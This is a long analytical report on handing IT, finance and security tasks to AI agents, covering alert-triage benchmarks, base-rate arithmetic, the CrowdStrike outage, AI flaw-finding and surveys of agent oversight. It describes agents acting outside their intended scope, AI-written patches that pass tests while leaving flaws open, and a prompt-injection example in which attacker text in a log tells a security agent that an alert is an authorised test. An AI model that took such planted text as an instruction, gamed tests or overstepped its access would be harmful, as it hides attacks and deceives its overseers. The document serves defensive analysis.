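Errors also compound when people do the work. A clerk who gets each of fifty steps right 99% of the time, and never checks earlier work, finishes without an error only about 60% of the time. Experienced staff avoid this partly by noticing that a total looks odd and going back to find out why. A fair comparison would therefore count the errors left after both people and AI systems have made their corrections. DBA-Bench comes close to doing so for databases, but the accounting comparison by Digits covers only one step in a much longer process.

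### When many companies' agents react alike

AI agents at different companies may not act independently, just as the steps within a task may not be independent. The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) explains that many agents could respond to the same signal in the same way at the same moment, even if none of them malfunctioned. The Bank of England warned in November about the market swings this could cause, and Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, had raised the concern in June in a speech titled *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026).

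A little statistics shows why this matters. Suppose *N* agents each buy or sell, with a typical order of size *s*, and the correlation between any two agents' orders is *ρ*. The typical gap between total buying and total selling is

*s*√(*N*(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)).

With 100 independent agents, the gap between buy and sell orders is about 10, because most purchases and sales cancel out. A correlation of 0.1 raises the gap to 33 orders, and perfect correlation raises it to 100. If the agents are selling, the price falls, which may prompt them to sell more, even if each agent is following a sensible rule for its own firm.

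If firms use the same few AI models, their agents might act alike without the firms knowing it. Using different models would not fully protect them if those models had learned from similar data. Human traders also follow one another, but more slowly, and a single software update can't change how they all behave. Breeden doubted that firms could rely on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

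The size of this risk is unknown. Few firms let agents trade yet, so there is little behaviour to observe. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the Bank announced in April that it would test for herding that could amplify selloffs in stressed markets. Herding could also occur outside trading. If thousands of companies gave agents control of their cash, and those agents all read the same alarming story about a bank, they could withdraw deposits faster than any finance director would have acted.

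### Which tasks the evidence supports delegating

Diagnosis is the IT task best suited to delegation. If an agent blames the wrong component, an engineer loses a few minutes, and agents now score well enough on diagnosis that their lists of likely causes are worth reading. Small repairs that can be reliably undone, such as restoring the previous version of a program, are a reasonable next step if something other than the agent tests the service afterwards. There is good reason to require approval before larger changes to a live system, because agents fail more than a third of the time even in the best test results. An agent also should not hold the credentials for both a database and all of its backups. Security incidents are harder still, because an attacker may be trying to mislead the agent.

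In finance, the evidence supports letting agents classify transactions and draft journal entries, with an accountant reviewing the doubtful ones before the month closes. At 90% accuracy, a batch of 2,000 entries would still contain 200 wrong ones. Matching payments to bank records also suits an agent, because the bank's figures expose many errors. The case is much weaker for letting an agent run the whole monthly close, where models perform worst, or release large payments alone, since a company often can't reverse them.

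These judgements will date quickly, as the best diagnosis score on ITBench-AA rose by nine points in six months. A company's own accounts may also be simpler or messier than any benchmark. Its finance department can test an agent on them by providing the raw records of a year it has already closed, without the finished accounts, and comparing the agent's books with the ones its auditors signed.

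## Should security-critical work be handed to AI tools?

Security work involves attackers who are trying to fool the defender, whereas an AI agent that repairs servers or matches invoices mostly deals with faults and honest mistakes. An attacker who learns how a security agent makes decisions can plan around it. The stakes also vary widely among cybersecurity tasks, which surveys of executives usually group together.

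Suppose a laptop in the accounts department contacts an unfamiliar foreign server at three in the morning. Detection software raises an alert, and an analyst in the security operations centre (SOC) either closes it or passes it to an investigator, who searches the logs to find out what happened beforehand and whether other machines did the same. If it looks like an attack, the team disconnects the laptop from the network and locks the user's account. Other staff look for flaws in the company's software and install patches to fix them.

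| Task | What a mistake does | How easily staff can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting alerts | Closes the alert on a real attack, or wastes an analyst's time | Easily, but only if someone looks at the closed alert again |
| Investigating | Gives the team a false account of what happened | Easily, while the original logs survive |
| Isolating a machine | Cuts a healthy laptop or server off from the network | Within minutes, though any lost business stays lost |
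| Changing access rights | Locks out staff, or lets an intruder in | Quickly for a locked account; never for data that an intruder has copied |
| Finding flaws | Sends programmers after a flaw that doesn't exist | Nothing to reverse, since live systems stay as they were |
| Patching | Breaks working software, or hides a flaw that remains open | Usually by restoring the old version, unless the machine no longer starts |

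Staff may never notice a wrongly closed alert, although they usually notice a wrongly isolated server within minutes. Sorting alerts can therefore be riskier to delegate than it looks. It seems like the safest task to hand over because closing an alert changes nothing on the network.

### Attackers already use AI agents

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, explains that attackers are using software designed for authorised practice attacks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked an AI agent for a way in, without saying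 how to look for one. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

That speed is a good reason to automate part of the response. If an alert arrives at three in the morning and the first analyst starts work at eight, the intruder has five hours. Attackers' tools will probably also improve. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models have solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The NCSC responded on 1 December by advising organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours.

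The NCSC's evidence also supports taking ordinary precautions. None of the weaknesses attackers exploited was new, and the agency thinks good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that the attackers' software is noisy, which makes it easy to detect, although future versions may be stealthier. A company that deletes a forgotten access key won't need an agent to catch someone using it later. Ninety minutes is also long enough for an on-duty analyst to respond.

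AI's success in cyber attacks doesn't show that it will work equally well in defence. *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), by Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, starts from a maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' are political. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out the rest of Chismon's argument. An attacker's tool gets a clear signal of success, because a break-in either works or doesn't, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defender's agent acts on systems the business is using, often with no clear sign of whether it has helped. Chismon concludes that companies cannot yet rely on agents for defence and should keep improving their security by traditional means.

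His own agency is nevertheless building Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC envisages these agents defending systems in ways that may not need human intervention. Chismon accepts that nobody has yet made such actions safe enough to deploy, so Cyber Shield is better evidence of the government's aims than of what companies can buy.

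### More alerts than analysts can read

Security analysts at large organisations face tens of thousands of alerts a day, nearly all of them harmless. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts cope by skimming for alerts the software rates as severe and by suppressing whole categories, which leaves gaps a skilled attacker can use. A company that refuses to let AI sort its alerts may therefore leave most of them unread. Outside help isn't always available either. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reports that some security firms can't keep up with a rise in attacks attributed to AI, though others dispute how widespread the problem is.

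An AI assistant can help analysts work faster. Ndichu and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which Microsoft tested its own product, Security Copilot, on 149 novices. Those with the assistant completed security tasks 25.9% faster, and Microsoft reported that they were about 44% more accurate. Experienced analysts gained less in a separate Microsoft test, where they were 22% faster and 7% more accurate. The novices knew whether they had the assistant, and Microsoft had an interest in both results.

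Even if the reported gain in speed is accurate, it is small compared with the number of alerts. If each task takes 25.9% less time, an analyst who used to handle 40 alerts in a shift can handle 54. A company with 10,000 alerts a day would then need 185 analysts instead of 250 to read them all, and few companies could afford even 185.

Handing more of the work to AI saves more time but introduces errors. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), by researchers who worked as analysts in a security operations center while introducing an AI assistant, cites a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. In that study, incident summaries that AI wrote alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts and AI wrote them together, the analysts needed less effort and the summaries were more readable and consistent.

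Few studies have tested AI under real working conditions. Of the 87 core studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed, a small minority drew their evidence from a working security operations center. *ContextBuddy* (2025) tested an assistant that shows analysts useful context for each alert, but it used simulated analysts and a user study with non-experts. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes a system in which several language models search logs in a structured workflow, but the system is not fully autonomous.

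### Agents that close alerts alone

In an October 2026 test, described in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues had agents sort security alerts without help. The researchers replayed four days of recorded network activity that included a staged attack and gave the agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of them caused by the attack. The agents could search the surrounding records before closing each alert or escalating it to an analyst. They followed five common designs: one made a few searches and decided, one searched step by step, one took a majority vote among several investigations, and two reviewed their own conclusions.

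The five designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. When their searches returned nothing, the agents often took that as evidence that the alert was harmless, and four of the five designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts in such cases. But an empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour.

Self-review introduced more errors than it fixed. One of the self-reviewing designs corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones into errors, and the other corrected 25 but changed 132. A company that adds "check your work" to an agent's instructions may therefore get more mistakes, at least in this kind of task. The agents also made about as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one, even though nobody may look at a closed alert again.

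Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA to correct these faults. One agent plans the investigation and proposes a decision, another runs the searches, a third challenges the proposal without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a fourth judges the dispute. The judge requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts. A fairly small open model, Qwen3.5 9B, did nearly as well in the same setup, so how the work was organised seems to have mattered more than the model's size.

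However, the data made the test easier than it looks. Two types of web-server error produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A rule that escalated only those two types would have beaten AIDA.

| Method | Attack alerts missed | Alerts sent to analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Five common agent designs | 40.4% to 70.2% | 8.5% to 14.0% |
| AIDA | 3.1% | 18.4% |
| A rule that escalates the two types of web-server error | 2.2% | 17.6% |

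Nobody could have chosen that rule so confidently in advance, and the same errors might nearly always be harmless on another company's network. Even so, AIDA's score mostly measures how well it recognised noisy scanning by an attacker looking for a way in. Only two of the 225 alerts concerned privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains greater rights over a system, so an agent could miss both and still catch more than 99% of the attack alerts.

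### Ten attacks in 10,000 alerts

A very accurate tool can still be wrong about most of the machines it flags. Suppose a company receives 10,000 alerts, of which 10 come from real attacks and the rest are harmless, and its tool classifies each kind correctly 99% of the time. On average, the tool flags 9.9 of the 10 attacks and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless alerts. If each alert concerns a different machine and the tool isolates every machine it flags, it will cut off about 100 healthy machines to stop about 10 attacks.

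In general, if a share *b* of alerts are real attacks, and the tool flags a share *s* of the attacks and a share *f* of the harmless events, the share of its flags that are real is

*bs*/(*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Here that comes to 9%. The result depends heavily on how rare attacks are, as the table shows for the same 99% tool.

| Real attacks per 10,000 alerts | Attacks flagged | Harmless events flagged | Share of flags that are real |
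|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 1,782 | 82 | 96% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 99.99 | 1% |

The top row is close to the mix in the test by Tsegai and colleagues, where 18% of alerts came from the attack. The bottom row is closer to ordinary work. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. AIDA's published scores imply that it wrongly escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts in the test. At the same error rates, it would catch nearly all of the 10 attacks in the middle row but also flag about 117 harmless events. A buyer who sees only the vendor's test results could easily expect the tool's alarms to be reliable, then find that nearly all of them are false.

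The same 99% tool is excellent at sorting alerts. It reduces 10,000 alerts to about 110, which a few analysts can read in a day, and the alerts it closes include an average of 0.1 real attacks. About 100 of the 110 are false alarms, and each wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time. If the tool isolated machines on the same evidence, each false alarm would instead interrupt someone's work.

A second check helps a great deal if it uses different evidence. If another test is also right 99% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the original tool's, running it on the 110 flagged machines will leave only one healthy machine flagged, along with 9.8 of the attacks. A phone call to the laptop's owner might provide that kind of evidence, but a second agent reading the same log entry probably wouldn't.

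Missed attacks are harder to measure than false alarms. If a tool misses 4 of the 10 attacks, about the rate of the best common design in the October test, those four are among roughly 9,900 closed alerts. A manager who rereads 100 of them at random has about a 4% chance of finding one. The company can learn much more by staging harmless practice attacks and counting how many the tool catches, because it knows which attacks took place.

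### A security tool has to read what attackers write

An AI tool that investigates attacks must read suspicious emails, file names, web requests and log entries, and the attacker may have written any of them. This exposes the tool to prompt injection. For example, an attacker might write in a web request that the activity is an authorised test and the alert can be closed. The server copies the request into its log, and the tool may close the alert after reading it.

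The NCSC's December 2025 analysis, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains why this is so hard to prevent. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form that expects ordinary data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent it by telling the database which part is the command and which is only data. A language model has no such internal boundary. It receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's text as one sequence and predicts what comes next. The NCSC therefore warned that developers may never eliminate prompt injection, and advised them to limit what a model can do if an attack succeeds.

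Developers train models to ignore planted instructions, and they add filters that look for them. These measures reduce the risk, but their published success rates can be misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 recent defences against prompt injection and related tricks, adapting their methods to each one. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority of the original evaluations had found rates close to zero. Newer models may resist better. But a security tool faces opponents who study its defences and keep trying, and the original tests did not include such opponents. Ndichu and colleagues list resistance to deliberate manipulation among the field's persistent gaps.

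People also fall for deceptive text such as phishing emails, and an analyst might believe a note about an authorised test too. One difference is that an attacker who finds wording that fools one copy of an agent can reuse it on every company that runs the same product. Another is that an analyst who has been fooled may warn colleagues, whereas an agent will usually repeat the mistake until somebody changes it.

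The harm an injection does depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If the agent can only sort alerts, a successful injection hides an attack but gives the intruder no new access. If the agent can change access rights, the intruder may get an account unlocked or promoted. Developers can reduce that danger by having one component read the hostile text and pass only a few fixed fields, such as a machine's address and a risk score, to another component that acts. This keeps planted sentences from reaching the second component, although the attacker may still influence the score.

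An attacker can also abuse an automatic defence without injecting anything. If a company's agent isolates any server that appears to be attacking others, someone who fakes the signs of an attack can get it to disconnect a server that customers need.

### The CrowdStrike outage

Security software can cause a disaster without an attacker or generative AI. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to its Falcon security software, which runs deep inside Windows to catch malicious programs early. The file made Falcon look for a 21st value when the program supplied only 20, so Falcon read memory outside the permitted area and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines failed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost the use of their computers.

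CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many crashed machines could not stay running long enough to receive the fix. Technicians had to restart them in a special mode and delete the file, often by hand, which was simple on one computer but extremely slow across millions.

An AI agent with similar rights could do similar damage by disconnecting machines, locking accounts or distributing a bad firewall rule. Martin reports that Chismon made the same point about botched defensive actions, saying they would look to some board members much like a successful attack, except that "the board can’t shout at an attacker over the phone".

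The analogy is imperfect because CrowdStrike sent one identical file to all of those machines within minutes, whereas agents at different companies judge each case separately. Their errors should therefore be more scattered, unless a vendor's update changes all the agents at once. But an agent may give different answers to the same alert on different days, so its mistakes are harder to predict and test for than the CrowdStrike crash, which engineers could trace to the faulty file and reproduce exactly.

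CrowdStrike's customers had a good reason to give Falcon such deep access, since malicious software can hide from a program with fewer rights. The outage is better evidence for releasing changes gradually than for removing security software. CrowdStrike later began sending the type of file that caused the outage to a small group of machines before the rest. A company can similarly limit an agent, for example by letting it isolate no more than 20 machines an hour without a person's approval. That limit would stop the agent from disconnecting the whole company, but it would also slow its response to a fast-spreading attack.

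### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

AI now finds software flaws in large numbers. In October 2026 Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in one monthly release, more than in all of 2020, its previous record year. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the company credits language models for the number found. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding flaws, models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

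Searching for flaws is among the safest security tasks to delegate, because the agent can work on a copy of the program and a mistaken report changes nothing. Defenders also benefit from finding a flaw before attackers do, but only once someone fixes it and users install the fix.

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, shows how large the backlog can become. It gives selected companies and open-source projects access to a powerful model to find flaws in critical software. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of findings in open-source programs, which volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) covers a review of that ledger seven months after the launch. The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, so maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

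The review came from VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in the whole ledger, including 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but recorded only 15 more fixes, or about one for every 800 findings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service because they did not consider the reported problems vulnerabilities.

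Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, objects that the ledger covers only open-source software. If Microsoft or Cisco uses the model to find a flaw in its own products and quietly fixes it, the ledger doesn't record the fix. The figure of 217 is therefore a poor measure of the project's total achievements. It is much better evidence about volunteers, who have to check whether each report is right and write a fix that doesn't break anything, whereas Microsoft can pay people to do this work.

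Anthropic has the same shortage of people at an earlier stage. By October its models had found over 29,000 candidate flaws, but its staff had been able to review only about 6,000. Anthropic calls human validation the bottleneck. An obvious response is to let AI write the fixes too.

*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* describes a test at the password-management company 1Password, in which Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated security flaws. They varied the instructions and the amount of help. A repair counted as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing how the program worked. Both models rarely succeeded. They often blocked some ways of exploiting a flaw but not others, or added code that passed the tests without removing the underlying cause.

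Results from six difficult flaws can't show how models would handle hundreds of simple ones, and both companies have since released stronger models. But the type of failure matters as much as its frequency. A patch that passes its tests but leaves the flaw open can be worse than no patch, because the team will think the flaw is fixed.

Companies that use the software, by contrast, have to install other people's patches. They often test each one first, since a fix for Windows can break another program. Johnson notes that widespread patching of AI-found flaws appears to have contributed to the recent outages in the United States. Installing everything within hours makes such failures more likely, but waiting leaves known flaws open to attackers. Setting priorities helps because few of the flaws are known to be exploited. Of the more than 4,000 Microsoft flaws patched by mid-October, only 26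 had appeared during the year in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to a security manager quoted by Krebs. An agent could usefully check a company's machines against that catalogue every morning and leave the other patches for normal testing.

Attackers may start to exploit a wider range of flaws. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with discoveries of flaws, though the NCSC expected attacks to increase. If attackers start exploiting flaws within a day of their publication, a list of flaws already under attack will be out of date by the time the agent reads it.

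### What happens to analysts' skills

Junior analysts learn by sorting alerts. After seeing several thousand harmless logins, they begin to notice the one that looks wrong. If an agent sorts the alerts, a company may save on junior staff this year but have nobody able to run a difficult investigation in five years. It would also lose the people who could take over when the agent fails, perhaps during the attack that disabled it.

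*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), based on interviews and other qualitative work with 25 people across the full range of SOC roles, identifies over-reliance on language models as a central concern among them. Their concern doesn't show that skills have declined, and measuring a decline would require following the same analysts for years, with and without AI.

There is better evidence from medicine, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. When working without the AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The patients in the two periods may have differed, and looking for growths on a screen is not the same as investigating a network. Still, the study suggests that even experienced people can get worse at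 doing a task unaided within months of starting to use AI.

Reading false alarms all day is not especially good training, and analysts who burn out and leave take their skills with them. An agent that removes the dullest alerts may give junior analysts more time to investigate real ones, if managers let them use the time that way. To maintain skills, a security operations center can have analysts work some cases without AI, including the practice attacks it already needs for measuring what the agent misses, although this will make the savings somewhat smaller than the vendor promised.

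### When delay costs more than a mistake

An automatic response makes sense when waiting for a person would cost more than the tool's mistakes. Suppose a share *p* of the tool's flags are real attacks. Let *L* be the average extra damage if the company waits for an analyst before isolating a machine under attack, and *C* the average cost of isolating a healthy one. Automatic isolation is cheaper on average when

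*L*/*C* > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

For the 99% tool with 10 attacks in 10,000 alerts, *p* is 9% and the right-hand side is about 10. The damage from waiting must therefore be more than about ten times the cost of a wrongly isolated machine. The table applies this rule to invented costs.

| Machine and time | Wrongly isolating it (*C*) | Waiting during a real attack (*L*) | *L*/*C* | Isolate automatically? |
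|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop at 3 a.m., with no analyst until eight | £20 | £10,000 | 500 | Yes |
| Office laptop at noon, with an analyst free in five minutes | £60 | £300 | 5 | No |
| Online shop's order server at noon, with an analyst free in five minutes | £5,000 | £10,000 | 2 | No |
| The same server at 3 a.m., with no analyst until eight | £10,000 | £200,000 | 20 | Yes |

The answer depends on the time of day. When no analyst is on duty, waiting does more harm, but mistakes also last longer because nobody will reconnect the order server until morning. Paying someone to answer the phone at night reduces both problems, and for the server it may be a better use of money than the agent.

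The quality of the evidence matters as much as the costs. If attacks are ten times rarer, the threshold rises from about 10 to about 100, and automatic isolation is cheaper only for the laptop at night. If an independent second check raises *p* to 91%, the threshold falls to about 0.1, and automatic isolation is cheaper in all four cases. A company may therefore gain more from a second source of evidence than from a faster response.

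Averages don't show how bad the worst outcomes can be, however. A company can survive 100 wrongly isolated laptops spread over a month, but losing 100 servers in the same minute could close it for the day. Chismon accounts for this in a framework for judging automated actions by their reach, impact, predictability and reversibility, and by how critical the affected system is. Isolating one laptop does well on nearly all of these criteria, while changing a firewall rule for the whole company does badly on most of them, even though the agent may need only one command for either.

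It is reasonable to give an agent more freedom to remove access than to grant it. Locking an ordinary account or ending a suspicious session is quick to reverse, and an intruder can do a lot of harm while waiting for a person to act. An agent could therefore do either alone at night, as long as it can't lock out the administrators who would have to correct its mistakes. Granting access is seldom as urgent. Refusing a legitimate request makes someone wait until morning, which is less harmful than approving an intruder who may copy the customer database overnight.

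## How wide is the gap between the authority AI systems hold and the controls on them?

Most surveys ask about either the authority AI agents hold or the controls on them, so comparing the two usually means mixing different samples. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reports the first results of a survey by EY and Oxford Economics that asked the same 1,754 leaders about both. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), 41% of the organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, 21% let them start financial transactions and 19% let them sign and execute contracts. Only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect trouble and recover from it.

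According to GameBusiness.jp's *AIエージェントの問題やニアミス、99％の組織が経験* (2026), the survey ran from 17 July to 19 August in 25 countries. Every respondent had some responsibility for AI at an organisation that already used agents and had annual revenue or a budget of at least $250 million. The results therefore don't represent business in general.

"Material" decisions include hiring and procurement. An agent can approve a purchase without being broadly autonomous, so the 41% is consistent with 2% of British financial firms having broadly autonomous agents. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports a much higher figure from a looser question. In a survey for the software company SAS, nearly 90% of 2,700 decision-makers said that agents play some role in decision-making.

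### At least 35% grant authority without full controls

The published percentages don't show how many organisations both grant material authority and lack full controls, but they do set limits on the number. Let *a* be the share that grants the authority and *c* the share that has a given control. The share that grants the authority without the control is at least

*a* − *c*, or zero if that is negative,

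and at most the smaller of *a* and 1 − *c*. With *a* at 41% and *c* at 6%, the answer is between 35% and 41%. The minimum applies if every organisation with full controls also lets agents make material decisions. In this sample, that leaves at least 614 organisations with the authority but not the full controls.

| Control | Share that has it | Share that grants material authority without it |
|---|---|---|
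| Can halt an agent or revoke its access at once | 65% | 0% to 35% |
| Oversees most or all agents in real time | 52% | 0% to 41% |
| Monitors most or all agents continuously and can export their audit logs | 26% | 15% to 41% |
| Also detects runaway behaviour before it does financial or operational harm | 11% | 30% to 41% |
| Also has a procedure to stop and roll back wrong actions | 6% | 35% to 41% |

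The gap depends heavily on which control a company needs. Every organisation that lets agents make material decisions might have a stop button, but most of them must lack early detection across their agents.

GameBusiness.jp reports that 39% of the organisations with full controls let agents start financial transactions, compared with 20% of the rest. That works out to about 371 organisations that allow it, 41 with full controls and 330 without, so nearly nine in ten of them lack full controls.

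A company without the full set of controls may still be watching its payments. If it has fifty agents, it might tightly control the five that handle payments and leave alone the 45 that summarise documents. It would fail EY's test, which requires controls to cover most or all agents. Another company could pass while neglecting the one agent that pays suppliers. EY says the test is a classification for this survey, not an audit standard. EY also sells advice on such controls, so it has some interest in making the test demanding.

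### Agents missing from the list

In a survey of 202 technology and security leaders, 47% lacked a reliable inventory of their AI agents, according to *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026). TechInformed reports that the research firm Enterprise Management Associates did the survey for Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents, and that all respondents came from organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents.

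Companies had paused indefinitely or discontinued 30% of their agent pilots, and many left those pilots' credentials and access to live systems in place. An attacker who finds one of these credentials can use it without disrupting anyone's work, so the theft may go unnoticed for months.

Agents also spread faster than IT departments can record them. IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 technology chiefs between January and April for *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (IBM Institute for Business Value, 2026). Of these, 70% said teams deploy technology faster than IT can track, and more than two-thirds said business units bypass IT to adopt AI. Their organisations expected to run an average of 1,661 agents by 2027, up 38%, which implies about 1,200 at the time of the survey. A few heavy users may account for much of that average, but even a company with a tenth as many agents would need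 a written record to keep track of them.

### Confidence about access

Executives' confidence is a poor guide to what their agents can reach. In the EMA survey, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents the minimum access for their tasks. At least 61% were therefore confident without limiting access to that minimum, though some were only somewhat confident, and some agents may have suitable access by luck. According to Cequence, the two-thirds who didn't limit access to the minimum rely on broad standing permissions that staff review periodically, rarely or never.

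Standing permissions can outlast the need for them. A company might let its invoice agent edit suppliers' bank details during a move to a new accounting system in March. If nobody withdraws that permission, a forged email in November could still lead the agent to redirect a payment. Checking the agent's authorisation at the time of the edit could block the change, but only 34.2% of respondents checked an agent's authorisation when it acted.

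Just over half (54.5%) enforced a separate identity for every agent, and another 32.2% required one but did not enforce the rule consistently. If two agents share an account, the log can show that the account changed a supplier's details but not which agent did it.

### A stop button without an alarm

The control organisations most often have is the ability to stop an agent, but this is of little use if they don't know when to stop it. In EY's survey, 65% of organisations could halt an agent at once, but GameBusiness.jp reports that 44% could stop agents and had no way to detect runaway behaviour before it did harm. That leaves about 21% that could both detect runaway behaviour in time and stop it.

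Similarly, only 32.2% of respondents to the EMA survey could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work. That may be fast enough when an agent has mislabelled some expenses, but it is too slow when one has sent an instant payment.

In the EY survey, chief executives were also less likely than other C-level executives to say their organisation could halt an agent immediately (46% against 67%). Chief executives may not know about controls their technical staff have installed, or technical heads may overrate controls they are responsible for. A timed drill would settle the question, but the survey recorded only opinions.

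Monitoring is weaker than the 52% figure for real-time oversight suggests. Only 26% of organisations could both monitor most or all of their agents continuously and export a log of each agent's actions. In the EMA survey, just over 46% could not easily produce a complete record of what a given agent had done in the previous thirty days. Without that record, an investigator who finds one misdirected payment can't easily tell whether there were others.

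The published figures on procedures for stopping and rolling back wrong actions cover only organisations with both broad monitoring and early detection. A little over half of these had such a procedure. They are some of the best-prepared organisations in the survey, so the share is probably lower among the rest. Some of the procedures may also never have been tried.

### Responsibility without control

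Two-thirds of technology chiefs surveyed for the IBM Institute for Business Value said they were accountable for outcomes in systems they did not fully control. This can happen when a sales department buys an AI agent on its own budget and expects IT to deal with the consequences.

The confusion extends beyond IT. In a Vanson Bourne survey of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million, 37% said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). Pogorelec doesn't name a sponsor, but the only executive he quotes is Chris Howarth, the chief executive of the technology consultancy Avanade, so Avanade may have commissioned the survey.

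Finance chiefs have to budget for the agents as well as control them. Their main worries about AI governance were uncertain costs, transparency and managing risks, according to Deloitte's *North American CFOs express concerns about AI governance and risk management* (2026).

### What 99% with a problem means

In EY's survey, 99% of organisations had at least one agent problem or near miss over twelve months that required someone to step in or put things right. This is the survey's most alarming figure, but it is one of the least informative because the survey did not measure severity. A leaked customer database and a misaddressed email that a clerk caught before it went out would both count.

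A figure near 100% is to be expected among organisations with many agents. If problems arose independently at an average of five a year, 99.3% of organisations would have at least one. The technology chiefs in the IBM Institute for Business Value study reported an average of 54 agent incidents a year. About nine of these (17%) were severe and took more than four hours to contain. Data exposure or a security breach was the most common main consequence, at 37%.

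Of the 1,204 organisations in the EY survey that reported a wrong action by an AI agent, 37% had at least one such action take effect and need correction, according to GameBusiness.jp. That is about 445 organisations, or a quarter of the whole sample.

The surveys give different figures for how many respondents have seen agents exceed their limits. In the EMA survey, 65% had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, while 33% in the EY survey said an agent had accessed, or tried to access, data, tools or systems beyond those intended. EMA's question covered a wider range of behaviour. For example, an agent that sends a customer an unauthorised discount through the normal email system has exceeded its scope without entering any system it shouldn't.

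The EMA and EY figures for harm are much closer. EMA's 65% consists of 36% with only a near miss and 29% with a measurable impact, which could mean data exposure, disruption, or financial or reputational damage, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*. The 29% is close to the quarter of EY's sample in which a wrong action took effect. EMA had only 202 respondents, which gives its figure a margin of error of about six points, so the difference could easily be chance. Both figures may also be too low, because a company that doesn't monitor its agents will miss some of the harm they do.

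### Organisations with full controls delegate more

Organisations with all the controls in EY's test had problems about as often as the others but dealt with them better. Among organisations that reported a wrong action, 77% of those with all the controls stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the rest.

The 6% amounts to 105 organisations, and not all of them had a wrong action to stop. If they reported wrong actions as often as the whole sample did, the 77% is based on about 72 organisations. The difference is then unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its 95% range is wide, at roughly 5 to 25 points.

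The gap could also be larger than the survey suggests. Organisations without good monitoring are more likely to miss a wrong action that took effect, so some of the 62% may have stopped only the wrong actions they noticed.

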